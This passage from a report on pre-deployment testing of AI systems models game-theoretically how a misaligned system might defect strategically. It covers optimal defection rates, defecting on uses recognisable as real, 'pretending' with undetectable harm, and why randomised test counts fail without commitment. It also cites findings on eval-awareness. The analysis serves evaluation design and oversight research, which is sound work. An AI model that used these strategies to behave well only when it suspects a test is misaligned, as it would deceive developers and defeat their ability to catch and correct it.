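| −0.001 | 0.20% | 14% | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.10% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

At u = −0.01, deployment is worthwhile for the system only if it defects in about 1% of uses, and a system that defects that often will almost certainly fail one of 1,000 tests. At u = 0.001, the system gains enough from ordinary work that it never risks defecting. Chen and colleagues call the first effect screening and the second disciplining.

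A developer could also use disciplining deliberately, by tolerating a few failures. Suppose u = −0.01 and the developer runs very many tests, with the pass mark set slightly below 99% compliance. A misaligned system would then keep its defection rate near 1% and almost always pass. This benefits the developer only if the harm from a defection is less than about 100 times the benefit of a properly completed task. For serious security holes, the strict rule is probably better.

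The lenient rule also requires the developer to commit to it. If even a misaligned system were worth deploying, the developer would be tempted to deploy it whatever the tests showed, and a system that expected this would always defect. The strict rule needs no commitment when screening is the developer's best option, because with enough tests the developer already wants to deploy after a clean result and refuse after a defection.

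Chen and colleagues show that the system's forgetfulness is essential here. If the system remembers its earlier tasks, the developer could still hide which task is real by randomising the number of tests. Suppose the developer commits to a number drawn from 0 to 1,000, each equally likely. A system that dislikes complying then does best to defect on the first task, which causes harm only if the developer drew 0, a 1 in 1,001 chance.

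Without commitment, this scheme fails. A system that counts its tasks knows that any task after the maximum number of tests must be real, so it defects there. The developer can foresee this, so it will deploy at that point only if it would have been willing to deploy without any tests. Working backwards from there, Chen and colleagues prove that testing never gives the developer a better expected result than deciding on its initial beliefs alone.

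### Tests that the system can partly recognise

Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the simple model that enough tests can make the harm as small as the developer likes. If some real uses contain information that could never appear in a test, the misaligned system can defect on those uses without risk. The next table again uses u = 0 and 1,000 tests.

| Real uses recognised as real | Chance of passing | Expected defections |
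|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 3.7 |
| 0.01% | 41% | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10 |
| 1% | 100% | 100 |

Once the system can recognise at least one real use in 1,001, it does best to comply whenever it is unsure. It then passes every test, and more tests do not help. If it recognises 0.01% of real uses, raising the number of tests to 10,000 cuts the expected number of defections from 4.1 to 1, but more tests cannot reduce it below 1.

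Recognising tests does less damage than recognising real use. If the system recognises 90% of the tests but can never be sure that it is in real use, the 100 or so tests it doesn't recognise still deter it. The expected number of defections rises about tenfold, to 37.

Clues that only hint at whether the system is being tested are less of a problem than clues that settle it. Chen and colleagues prove that if every clue the system might see has at least some fixed chance of appearing in each test, enough tests will expose almost every misaligned system that would rather stay undeployed than comply. A developer should therefore try to include in its tests everything the system could meet in use. This may be impossible for the most dangerous tasks. Models probably do not perform many of these tasks yet, so being given one suggests to the system that it is being tested, according to *UK AISI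 Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026).

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports that current models often state that they are in a test, so treating tests and real use as a single information set is already only an approximation. But telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference to their behaviour, and all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what a misaligned system in the evaluation game would do.

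### Defections that the tests miss

Testers may also fail to notice a defection. If they catch each one only half the time, at random, the system's best rate doubles and the expected number of defections rises from 3.7 to 7.4. The developer can make up for this by running twice as many tests.

Running more tests does not help against harm that testers never notice. Kovařík and colleagues represent such harm with a third action, pretending, in which a misaligned system gains as much as it can without any risk of detection. By the formula for u, if pretending is worth at least 1/1001 of a defection, the system does best to pretend every time, and it then passes every test. If pretending is worth 5% of a defection, the system gains as much over 10,000 uses as it would from 500 open defections.

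Honest mistakes cause the opposite problem. Suppose an aligned assistant accidentally writes insecure code in one of every 1,000 tasks on average. It then passes all 1,000 tests only 37% of the time, as often as the strategic misaligned system. A clean result would therefore leave the probability of misalignment at 50%, although the limit of 3.7 expected defections would still hold.

How well the method works therefore depends on the task. Chen and colleagues give mathematical proof as an example of work that is easy to check, and are more doubtful about long-term planning. They suspect that the most economically valuable tasks may also be the hardest to grade and to imitate in a test.
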